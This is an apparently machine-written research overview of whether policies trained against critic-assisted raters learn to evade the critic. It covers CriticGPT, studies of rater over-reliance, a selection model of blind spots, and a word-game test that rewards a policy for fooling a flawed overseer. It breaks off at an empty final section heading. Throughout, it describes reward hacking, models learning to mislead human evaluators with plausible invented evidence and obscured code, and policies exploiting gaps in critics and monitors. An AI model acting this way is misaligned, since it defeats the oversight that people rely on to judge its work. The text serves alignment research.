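# Policies trained against AI-assisted raters: do they learn to evade the critic?

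## How a critic changes what human raters reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT, because people can often recognise a good answer even when nobody can write a formula for one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual process. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, and developers use their preferences to train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give. They then use the reward model to optimise the policy, which is the model under training.

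All of this depends on the annotators, or raters, being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Faced with unfamiliar code or a summary of a long document, they often can't, at least in the time they have. A rater who overlooks a flaw rewards it, and the policy learns to write answers that look right. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, proposed a remedy at OpenAI: a second model, the critic, reads each answer and points out its flaws to the rater. The hope is that checking a reported bug takes less skill than finding one. (Reinforcement learning also uses the word "critic" for a network that estimates future reward. That is a different thing and plays no part here.)

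Training a policy on the scores of AI-assisted raters changes the answers they judge, which makes it different from using a critic to help raters judge a fixed set of answers. The policy might stop giving flawed answers, but it might also drift towards whatever flaws the critic misses.

### The assisted-rating loop

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a later OpenAI paper, gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". This looks sensible but is insecure, because files in a different directory whose name begins the same way also pass the check.

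The policy first writes an answer, usually several for the same prompt. The critic reads the prompt and the answer and attaches comments to quoted passages. In this example, it quotes the line with the path check and explains how an attacker could get round it. The rater reads the answer and comments together, decides which comments to believe, and gives a score. A reward model trains on many such scores until it can predict the score a rater would give a new answer. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

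The critic affects the policy only by changing the scores raters give. The reward model learns to predict those scores, and in the plain version of the loop it sees only the prompt and answer, not the critic's comments. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques lowered the average score raters gave a model's summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Developers also have to decide whether to freeze the critic while the policy trains or co-train it alongside the policy. A co-trained critic is usually rewarded for lowering the policy's reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use a judge model in place of a human rater. If a fraction r of the judge's votes go to the answer, the policy earns r and the critic earns 1 − r.

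Neither OpenAI paper trained a policy on ratings from critique-assisted raters. Saunders and colleagues trained their models by imitation only. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critique assistance for the raters, but they found it too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies. They added that this assumption might fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent biases could damage training. Consistent biases are more harmful because random rater errors tend to average out over thousands of scores, whereas if raters make the same error every time a certain kind of answer comes up, the policy can learn to trigger it.

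### Three ways a flaw survives

The critic may simply miss the flaw. Sometimes it lacks the ability, but Saunders and colleagues found evidence of a stranger failure. They compared two ways of using the same model to pick the better of two summaries: by its estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw, and by the critiques it could write, as humans graded them. Picking by the estimate worked better, and the gap did not close as the models grew. Something in the model registered that a summary was poor without its being able to put the reason into words that a rater could use. (On two of their four synthetic tasks, adding numbers and answering multiple-choice reading questions, the gap went the other way, so this is no general law.)

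A rater may also dismiss a flaw that the critic reports. When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors critiques that a model had already filled in, the contractors commonly deleted some of the comments. They were presumably often right to, but a rater who cannot check a comment has to guess. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) measured raters' errors on the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker, which gives verdicts as well as evidence, was least confident. When the fact-checker's verdict was right and raters could read both the verdict and the reasoning, they still misjudged 14% of the sentences. Raters working alone misjudged about 29% of the same sentences.

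A blind spot is a kind of flaw that goes unpenalized because the critic does not report it or the rater does not believe the report. Both cases have the same effect on the policy, since training does not discourage a flaw that doesn't lower the reward. But they need different fixes, because improving the critic's ability to find a flaw does not help if raters won't believe its reports.

Finally, a critic can change what raters reward by raising false objections. A rater who spends time on a bug that does not exist has less attention for real ones, and a rater who believes in it may mark down a correct answer and choose a flawed one instead. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may be impossible to tell from a good critique of a poor one. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, when the fact-checker's verdict was wrong, raters who saw the verdict and its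 reasoning did worse than raters with no help. Showing only search results and quoted evidence was safer. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall when it was wrong. Once raters had gained practice, however, evidence alone no longer helped, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than no assistance.

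McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that make more claims are more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. They could tune their critic's trade-off between missed and invented bugs, but did not know which balance would produce the best policy.

### A selection model

Some simple arithmetic shows how these error rates build up over training. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment.

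Suppose training runs in rounds. In each round the policy writes many answers, raters accept some of them, and the policy retrains to imitate the accepted ones. If a type of answer starts with share p and raters accept it at rate a, its weight among the accepted answers is p·a. The next round multiplies by a again, so after k rounds the weight is p·aᵏ, and dividing by the sum over all types gives the share:

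share of type i after k rounds = pᵢaᵢᵏ / Σⱼ pⱼaⱼᵏ

The formula is cruder than real reinforcement learning, but it isn't arbitrary. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses generators that retrain on whichever of their own outputs people pick. When people choose among very many samples, each round multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of its reward r(x), up to a normalising constant. The paper also shows that t such rounds give the same distribution as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t on drifting from the starting model. Setting r = ln a gives the formula above. So k need not be a literal number of rounds, and a large k can represent strong optimisation under a weak penalty.

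Suppose the policy starts with 60% correct answers, 36% answers with a flaw the critic can detect (type V) and 4% with a flaw it can't (type H). Unassisted raters accept 70% of correct answers and 80% of both kinds of flawed answer, because the flawed ones look slightly better. The critic lowers the acceptance rate for type V to 20% and leaves type H at 80%.

| Rounds (k) | Correct, no critic | Correct, with critic | Type V, with critic | Type H, with critic | Answers that assisted raters accept |
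|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 4% | 52% |
| 1 | 57% | 80% | 14% | 6% | 64% |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | 1% | 9% | 70% |
| 10 | 28% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 72% |
| 20 | 9% | 51% | 0% | 49% | 75% |
| 30 | 3% | 21% | 0% | 79% | 78% |

Without a critic, the policy gets steadily worse. Raters mistakenly reward flawed answers slightly more than correct ones (0.8 against 0.7), so every round multiplies the ratio of correct to flawed answers by 0.875.

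With the critic, the share of correct answers rises quickly and then falls slowly. Type V is nearly gone by round 3, when 90% of answers are correct. After that, only H competes with the correct answers, and the critic does nothing about H, so the ratio of correct answers to H shrinks by the same factor of 0.875 per round as it would without a critic. H takes about 20 rounds to become as common as correct answers only because it started so rare. An experimenter who stopped at round 10 would accurately report 80% correct answers, against 28% for unassisted raters, but could infer very little from that result about round 30.

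The last column shows that assisted raters accept more answers in every row, from 52% at the start to 78% at round 30. Acceptance keeps rising even while the correct share falls from 90% to 21%. This is reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while the quality it was supposed to measure stays flat or falls. Kenton and colleagues describe it as a policy learning to exploit systematic errors in the reward signal. Because the reward curve alone can't reveal it, researchers detect it with ground truth (an independent check of correctness) or with a stronger grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a panel of stronger models rejected a growing share of the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit.

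Suppose the developers update the critic at round 20, so that raters now accept H at 0.2 as well. The acceptance rate immediately drops from 75% to about 45%, and after five more rounds more than 99% of the answers are correct. Recovery is quick because half the answers were still correct at the time of the update. If the developers had kept the critic frozen until round 100, about one answer in 40,000 would have been correct. Under the formula, recovery would then take another dozen rounds or so, but a real policy might not sample a single correct answer to learn from.

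### When exploitation moves to a blind spot

The policy shifts to exploiting a blind spot only if raters accept some type of flawed answer it can produce more often than they accept correct answers. In each round, a type of answer becomes more common if raters accept it more often than the policy's average answer. As the types that raters accept less often disappear, that average approaches the acceptance rate of correct answers, so a flawed type must exceed that rate to keep becoming more common.

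A critic can change this outcome by catching H only occasionally. If it lowers the rate at which raters accept H from 0.8 to 0.6, they still accept most answers of type H, but after 20 rounds more than 99% of answers are correct, because raters accept correct answers at the higher rate of 0.7. Helping raters recognise correct answers would also work. If they accepted those at 0.85, the share of H would fall even if they still accepted H at 0.8.

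The older AI alignment literature has a more pessimistic version of this idea. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, warns that after one bad behaviour is penalised, the next-best option may be a close variant that just escapes the penalty. In the selection model, the new flaw need not resemble the old one. The next-best answer may also be a correct one, a possibility the entry does not mention.

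*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) is the closest real test of this arithmetic, though it had neither human raters nor a critic. The team trained a small policy on mathematics problems, with a model judge comparing each answer with a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept junk that contains no mathematics. Before training, the team measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of junk (p) and how often the judge accepted each kind (a). In all 12 main runs where exploitation set in, the kind with the highest p·a was the first to increase sharply. The kind with the highest a was first in 6 of the 12 runs, and the kind with the highest p was first in 2. In several runs, another kind later overtook the first, and in each case the judge accepted the later kind more often, as one would expect from a formula in which the power of a outgrows p.

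Their results also fit the threshold. On easy problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted roughly two thirds of the policy's early answers, no junk took over. On hard problems, they accepted about a fifth, so the threshold was lower, and all the exploitation happened there. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. When the team blocked the winning kind of junk by rule in two repeat runs, a different kind took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 of the 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues also compared two judges directly, and policies more often exploited the one with the higher overall accuracy. Measuring how far a critic raises raters' average accuracy is therefore not enough, because the average can improve while one kind of flaw stays above the threshold.

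It is unclear how much of this carries over to assisted human raters. The team had to plant the junk by fine-tuning because their starting policy produced it in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. A human rater would also be unlikely to accept it. The runs support the arithmetic of selection, but the acceptance rates of assisted raters still have to be measured.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two types of flaw, V and H, both present from the start, so one update to the critic at round 20 appears to solve the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on the exploits that a policy had found, then trained a policy again. An independent quality score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new. In terms of V and H, a third type of flaw had already been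 present, perhaps at a share too small for anyone to notice.

The arithmetic also assumes that correct answers are accepted at a rate of 0.7 with or without a critic, but false objections would lower that rate. The critic that brings H down to 0.6 eliminates it if correct answers stay at 0.7. If the same critic's false objections bring correct answers down to 0.55, H is above the threshold again, and by round 40 only 32% of the answers are correct. A critic that objects to everything equally is worse than no critic, because it gives selection no basis for favoring correct answers.

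How often critics object to sound work depends on the system and the task. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted the flags that AI reviewers raised on clean copies of scientific papers. Leaving aside two open-weights systems, fewer than 9% of each reviewer's flags on astrophysics papers were clearly false, while on machine-learning papers three reviewers had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%. These rates are shares of flags, but the selection model requires the number of correct answers that raters reject because of false flags, and one persuasive false flag can be enough to make a rater reject an answer.

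Lastly, selection limits what a policy can discover, because it only reweights what the policy already produces. Ferbach and colleagues prove that their process converges on the highest-reward outputs among those with some probability at the start. A flaw that the policy never samples is harmless, however much raters would like it. Rare flaws are also harmless for a while. In the main experiment of Lyu and colleagues, no planted junk took over at the lowest dose, 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples. But those runs were short, and rarity gives less protection than it seems to. With acceptance rates of 0.8 and 0.7, making H ten times rarer at the start delays it by only 17 rounds.

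## Human raters helped by model-written critiques

### Raters without a critic

Standard training can make wrong answers more convincing, which is the problem critics are meant to fix. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in models trained with ordinary methods and not instructed to deceive. They used open models of about seven billion parameters, which was small even then. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. Both tasks have ground truth. Readers with no time limit had determined the right option for each question, and each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

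The team trained the question-answering model twice, each time against a different reward model. One reward model predicted the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. The other predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for them. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the suite. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

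Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training run | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
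|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from untimed judges | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. (The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.) In the first run, evaluators became less accurate than chance. They had started only slightly above it, since they had just three minutes to check a passage of several thousand words, so the study describes people near the limit of what they can check. The flawed reward seems to have caused the damage. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

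Training changed the kinds of errors the models made. The question-answering model had invented evidence that was sometimes nonsensical, and it could switch from defending one option to defending the other, but after training its invented evidence was plausible and its arguments were consistent. The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators stopped following the logic and relied on tests. Wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though training had never used those tests. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not being lazy.

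Here the policy shifted toward errors that unassisted people miss. A critic might have caught some of them, such as invented quotations, which are easy to expose by searching the passage. But Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators no AI help. They remark that most research on assisting evaluators, with the exception of Saunders and colleagues' work, had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors.

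### Labelers with critiques in 2022

Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to summarise one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. These labelers also wrote misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that would take a reader a long time to find, and recorded the flaw. Other labelers then looked for flaws in honest human summaries, misleading human summaries and the model's summaries, with no time limit. In half of the conditions they worked alone, and in the other half they saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt with a click.

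Labelers who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They found the planted flaw in 45% of cases, compared with 27% without help. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reports valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, which suggests that labelers with critiques were not reporting flaws indiscriminately. The largest gains were in reports of minor flaws and of information that a summary had left out.

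The assisted labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. How far a policy could exploit this depends on whether they miss some kinds of flaw more than others, which the average doesn't show. If labelers catch some kinds nearly always and others nearly never, the policy could produce the kinds they miss and lose almost no reward, whereas it would lose some reward for every kind if they missed each about half the time. Saunders and colleagues raise the same worry about their own measurements, which are much less trustworthy if labelers overlook flaws systematically rather than independently of each other.

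The share of answers in which labelers found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Some of this increase reflects real improvement. But even among answers in which a labeler had already found a flaw, those from larger models were harder for a critic of a given size to criticise usefully. However, critics improved faster than answers became harder to criticise, so a large model was better at criticising its own summaries than a small model was at criticising its own.

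This result does not predict what would happen in training, because these pre-ChatGPT models had learned by imitating people and had not yet been rewarded for answers that got past a critic. Saunders and colleagues say they do not know whether the favourable trend would hold if both the answering model and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

In an appendix, the researchers state that training on assisted ratings would reward answers in which people find no flaw even with a critique model's help. They relate this to a type of problem in complexity theory, which asks whether there is an answer for which no convincing critique exists. The analogy is encouraging, because a judge who can only check critiques can settle harder problems this way than by checking answers directly. But the theoretical condition covers every possible critique, whereas the labelers saw at most eight.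 An answer can therefore pass either because it has no flaws or because the critique model did not mention the flaws it has.

### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

Saunders and colleagues found the gap between a model's estimates and its critiques with their generator-discriminator-critique comparison, in which one model does three tasks. The model writes summaries (generation), estimates the probability that a summary contains a flaw without naming the flaw (discrimination), and describes a flaw (critique).

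To put these different kinds of output on the same scale, the team converted each into the quality of a chosen summary. For generation, the model writes one summary and people rate it. For discrimination, the model writes two summaries, and people rate the one with the lower estimated probability of a flaw. For critique, the model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, the team keeps the summary that does better on these judgments, and people rate it. Subtracting the critique result from the discrimination result gives the gap that matters here. A positive gap means the model's estimates contain information about quality that its critiques do not convey.

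In one of the paper's examples, a narrator describes a quiet king who does everything himself and turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The model's summary says the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the right critique is that the summary should mention the game. Suppose a second summary does mention it, and the model estimates an 80% chance of a flaw in the first summary and 20% in the second. Choosing the summary with the lower estimate gives the right result. But if the model's critique of the first summary is about the narrator's age and its critique of the second is about a missing detail, a person would grade both flaws as minor, and the critiques would give no reason to prefer either summary.

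The gap was positive for summaries and also for a logic puzzle in which the model assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds. This is odd, because a critique of the puzzle only has to name a clause that fails. If anything, the method favours critiques, because a person discards the invalid ones but does not filter the estimates.

An unexplained flaw of this kind would be unusually easy for a policy in training to exploit. If the policy and the critic come from the same model, as they did here, something in the policy already distinguishes answers with the flaw from answers without it. Reinforcement learning can amplify an existing distinction more readily than it can create a new one. That last step is an inference, since nobody trained a policy in these experiments.

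The gap may also not always reflect hidden knowledge of flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognise a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler makes more mistakes. It would then be right about the summary without having detected any particular flaw. McAleese and colleagues later trained classifiers to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still described the bug about 54% of the time. So critiques can identify flaws that a discriminator misses, and neither method reveals everything a model could detect.

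### CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings. Like other policies trained this way, it could learn to write critiques that only look good. Contractors may be unable to check an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code, so the team had them insert the bugs themselves, which gave them known errors to check the critiques against.

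A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. They then ran an existing critic on the code, having been told to write a bug that it would miss in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but reports that the check made the bugs noticeably subtler. The contractor then compared three model-written critiques with their own description, scoring each on whether it caught the bug, missed other serious problems, or contained nitpicks or invented problems, and on how good it was overall. The team used the overall rankings to train a reward model and then the critic. A search procedure sampled 28 critiques for each piece of code and selected one by its predicted score, with an adjustable bonus for commenting on more passages.

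Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. It also caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested, so critics today would presumably do better.

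The "naturally occurring" errors came from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem, so they include no errors that raters overlook. The team partly filled this gap by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, but they show that raters were rewarding answers with serious flaws that a critic could find. Flaws that both the rater and the critic miss would not appear in any of these tests.

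CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Its comments on the "/safedir" function include a correct security warning, but others exaggerate minor issues, such as the function opening files only for reading.

Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, and graders preferred the teams' critiques 60% of the time. The teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though still more than the contractors' unaided critiques. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. If raters who score answers also filter out false objections more than they supply missing ones, they offer some protection to correct answers but little against a flaw that the critic leaves out.

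McAleese and colleagues report one experiment in which contractors judged answers whose correctness was known. The contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running any code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The team suspects this is because ChatGPT made many attempts at each problem before one passed, while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. Reinforcement learning creates a similar imbalance, since a policy makes a huge number of attempts during training. But nobody had selected these solutions for getting past a critic, so the result is at most suggestive.

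### Bugs made by people and bugs found by a policy

To collect training data for CriticGPT, contractors edited code by hand, looking for bugs that a critic missed. The team replaced that critic twice during data collection, moving from ChatGPT to an early version of CriticGPT. The contractors were a kind of adversary, but no policy was learning which of its own errors the critic failed to report.

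The two kinds of adversary would find different flaws. The critic may miss a bug in one of three attempts and catch it in the other two. In the selection model, raters accept a flawed answer at a rate of 0.2 when the critic reports the flaw and 0.8 when it doesn't, so they would accept answers with this bug at an average rate of 0.4. Correct answers, which they accept at a rate of 0.7, would displace them. Under those numbers, a flaw spreads only if the critic catches it less than one time in six, and three attempts are far too few to distinguish such a flaw from an ordinary hard one. The contractors' check makes bugs harder to catch in general, but it is not designed to find the errors that would survive a long training run.

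McAleese and colleagues also acknowledge that the bugs people inserted had a quite different distribution from those that models produce naturally. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural errors, this version could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. The longer critiques from the search procedure made up some of the loss. Training had therefore made the critic better at catching contractors' bugs but worse at catching other errors that a policy might well produce. The team suggested training models to insert bugs that look more like a model's own mistakes, but left that to later work.

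### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Even when a critic reports a flaw, raters have to give the report the right weight. Most of Google DeepMind's research on this has concerned fact-checking. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the company's early work, Bridgers (2024) explained that an overall gain in accuracy can hide over-reliance, in which raters do worse with an assistant that is wrong than they would have done alone. They may do much better on the cases where the assistant is right, so if it is usually right, the average rises anyway. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which raters reject or ignore an assistant that is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a DeepMind paper on the company's safety plans, warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer, which would defeat the purpose of having a person there.

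Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of presenting the assistant's work, each with a separate group of raters, on the sentences the assistant was least confident about. Only one, showing evidence without verdicts, significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters over-relied on verdicts that came with reasoning, even though the interface displayed warnings in several places that the summary and the evidence could be misleading, and described any verdict as a prediction that might be wrong.

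In one of the nine conditions, raters saw two reports that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. This removed both the over-reliance and the benefit. Raters did about as well as they would have unaided, whether or not the assistant's own verdict was right, and Jain and colleagues think the raters may have ignored the reports. The debate had only one exchange and the human judges could look things up themselves, so the result is weak evidence about debate as a training method.

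Over-reliance on the assistant matters more when the ratings train a policy. Raters working alone make different mistakes from one another and from the assistant. If they all defer to the same assistant, they repeat its mistakes, and the policy has to get past only one checker. Such consistent errors make the reward exploitable. Showing raters evidence without a verdict should keep their judgments more independent, although Jain and colleagues measured accuracy on existing answers from Google's Gemini and did not train a policy on the ratings.

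The same concern applies to their best overall result. The fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. When the team kept the fact-checker's confident verdicts and sent the remaining 280 sentences to people, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people could see the fact-checker's evidence. This division of labor is sensible for a fixed set of sentences. But a policy trained against it could learn to make errors that the fact-checker confidently accepts, and no human rater would see them.

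More recent work suggests the gains are less general. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Rishub Jain, who also worked on the DeepMind study, moved beyond fact-checking to nine datasets that also cover expert knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the assistant, dividing the work by confidence added only 0.4 percentage points to the model's accuracy of 68.9%, though the same method had helped with fact-checking. The model was wrong and the human majority right in only 8.9% of cases, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which cases those were.

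Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points when the suggestions were right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when the suggestions were wrong. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions, and very little from people catching the model's errors. The team also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts the model was unsure about. This helped with reading comprehension and fact-finding but failed on all three deception datasets, presumably because the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation and not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

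Neither form of help was a critique, so these numbers do not show how raters would respond to a list of alleged flaws. They are still relevant to whether human raters can be relied on to notice when the assistant is wrong. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and specialists might do better.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

None of these studies trains a policy on scores from critic-assisted human raters and then measures which flaws remain, and no other published study that does so has turned up so far. A systematic search might find one, and a company could easily have done something similar for a commercial model without reporting it.

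Researchers could usefully show the programs from Wen and colleagues' trained model to evaluators who have a good critic, which would reveal whether critiques expose the tricks that work on unassisted people. But combining existing results in this way could not show what a policy learns once those tricks stop working.

The comparison that McAleese and colleagues found too expensive would need a task whose correct answers are hidden from both the raters and the critic. Experimenters would have to sort the remaining errors by kind at several points during training. If the policy were learning to evade the critic, a growing share of those errors would fall in blind spots while approval continued to rise. Sorting is necessary because, in the selection model, early results look excellent whether or not a blind spot is growing.

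The experiment would take a lot of human time. The reward model needs new human ratings as the policy's answers change, and McAleese and colleagues' contractors needed most of an hour to review a single piece of code carefully. Raters would also change during the run. In the DeepMind experiments, the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first round and the last, by which time the assistance that had worked best no longer helped. An experimenter would have to distinguish the effects of the policy learning to evade the critic from those of raters learning to work without it. This is one reason to begin with simulated raters whose flaws are known and do not change.

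## A word game in which the rater's flaws are known

Experimenters can simulate a rater with a short computer program and deliberately write in every mistake it makes. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025), Yoav Tzfati and colleagues used such raters, which they call overseers, to train a small language model to give clues in a word game. A flawed overseer supplied the reward, and a flawless one then checked how good the clues were. Researchers call this arrangement sandwiching, because the model sits between a weaker and a stronger evaluator. The programs are fast and the game has an exact score, so the team could run a full training for each combination of flaw and assistance, a comparison that is missing for human raters.

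### The game and its overseers

The game is a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. There are six good words and four bad words, and the policy gives a one-word clue. A guesser then picks words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops as soon as it picks a bad one. The guesser is a fixed embedding model, which represents each word as a list of numbers and computes similarity from those. The true score is the number of good words the guesser picks before stopping.

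In an invented example, the clue is "ocean" and the guesser's ranking begins whale, ship, shark, island, beach, pirate. Shark and pirate are bad words. The guesser picks whale and ship, then hits shark, so the true score is 2.

Each overseer is a Python function that can only ask which of two words is closer to the clue. The robust overseer has no flaws. It finds the closest bad word, counts the good words that are closer still, and arrives at 2. The others go wrong in different ways:

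- The lazy overseer checks only four of the six good words, so it sometimes scores a clue too low. If it skips whale, it counts 1.
- The negligent overseer checks only two of the four bad words. If it skips shark, it takes pirate to be the closest bad word, counts four good words ahead of it, and awards 4.
- The biased overseer checks everything but halves the similarity of two of the bad words. If shark is one of them, it drops below island and beach, and the score is again 4.

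Tzfati and colleagues compare the flawed overseers to people reviewing a draft law. A lazy reviewer doesn't think through all of its benefits, a negligent one misses a legally significant detail, and a biased one is too attached to some part of the draft to judge its effects properly. The most useful feature of the design is that the negligent and biased overseers make nearly the same errors for different reasons.

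### Three protocols

Under direct scoring, the overseer works out a score for the clue by itself.

Under consultancy, the policy also lists its target words. The overseer only has to decide whether the guesser will pick all of them before any bad word. The overseer no longer needs to go through the good words, so its laziness stops mattering.

Under the critiques protocol, the team trained a second model, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic reads the clue and the targets and makes three claims of the form "the guesser will pick this bad word before that target." The overseer rejects the answer if at least one claim holds. Because the overseer no longer has to search the bad words, its negligence stops mattering as well.

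Suppose the policy gives the clue "ocean" and names "whale", "ship", "island" and "beach" as its targets. Under consultancy, a negligent overseer that skips "shark" compares the targets with "pirate" and accepts all four. If a critic claims that the guesser will pick "shark" before "island", the same overseer makes that one comparison, finds the claim true and rejects the answer. The biased overseer makes the same comparison but first halves the similarity for "shark", so "island" comes out closer and the overseer dismisses a correct objection.

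Consultancy and critiques produce a yes or a no, which the team had to turn into a number. When an accepted list earned one point per target and a rejected list earned nothing, the policy became so cautious that it named only one word, because a wrong target would lose the whole reward and a right one would add only a point. If three targets are certain to be right, adding a fourth raises the expected reward only if its chance p of being right satisfies 4p > 3, or p > 75%.

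The team instead made the reward grow exponentially with the number of targets. In simplified form, an accepted list of n targets earns bⁿ and a rejected list earns nothing. Adding another target is then worthwhile when p·bⁿ⁺¹ > bⁿ, or p > 1/b, however many targets the policy has already named. The team also adjusted b for every training batch so that the policy could not gain just by naming more or fewer targets for clues of the same quality.

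### Paying the policy to fool the overseer

A successful training run shows only that one policy, with one set of training settings, did not exploit the overseer's flaws. A longer run or a stronger model might exploit them. Tzfati and colleagues therefore borrowed an idea from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and rewarded the policy for scoring well with the flawed overseer and badly with a flawless reference overseer. If a policy with that incentive still gives good clues, the protocol is probably hard to exploit.

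The adjusted reward depends on the overseer's reward Rₒ, the reference overseer's reward Rᵣ and the strength of the incentive α. The team designed it to leave the reward unchanged whenever the two overseers agree. The simplest formula that behaves this way is

R = Rₒ + α(Rₒ − Rᵣ)

With α = 0.75, the strength used in the main runs, the "ocean" clue earns 4 + 0.75 × (4 − 2) = 5.5 from a negligent overseer that skips shark. A clue that truly scores 4 earns 4, and one that truly scores 5 earns 5. The incentive therefore makes "ocean" the policy's best choice of the three, whereas without it the best choice would be the clue that truly scores 5.

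An earlier version of the incentive changed the reward even when the overseers agreed, and it made policies worse even with a robust overseer. With that version, a low score would have been weak evidence that the policy had found a flaw to exploit.

In the selection model, the incentive increases a hidden flaw's advantage over correct answers, so a blind spot that might otherwise take a very long run to show up can appear in a short one. The test is deliberately harsher than ordinary training. A failure shows that the policy can reach a blind spot, though it might never do so in ordinary training. The test also requires a flawless overseer, so developers can use it only on tasks where they can independently tell good answers from bad ones.

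Under the critiques protocol, the reference overseer ignores the critic and checks every bad word itself. A negligent overseer disagrees with the reference overseer only when the critic has failed to report a real problem, so the incentive directly rewards the policy for evading the critic.

### What happened in training

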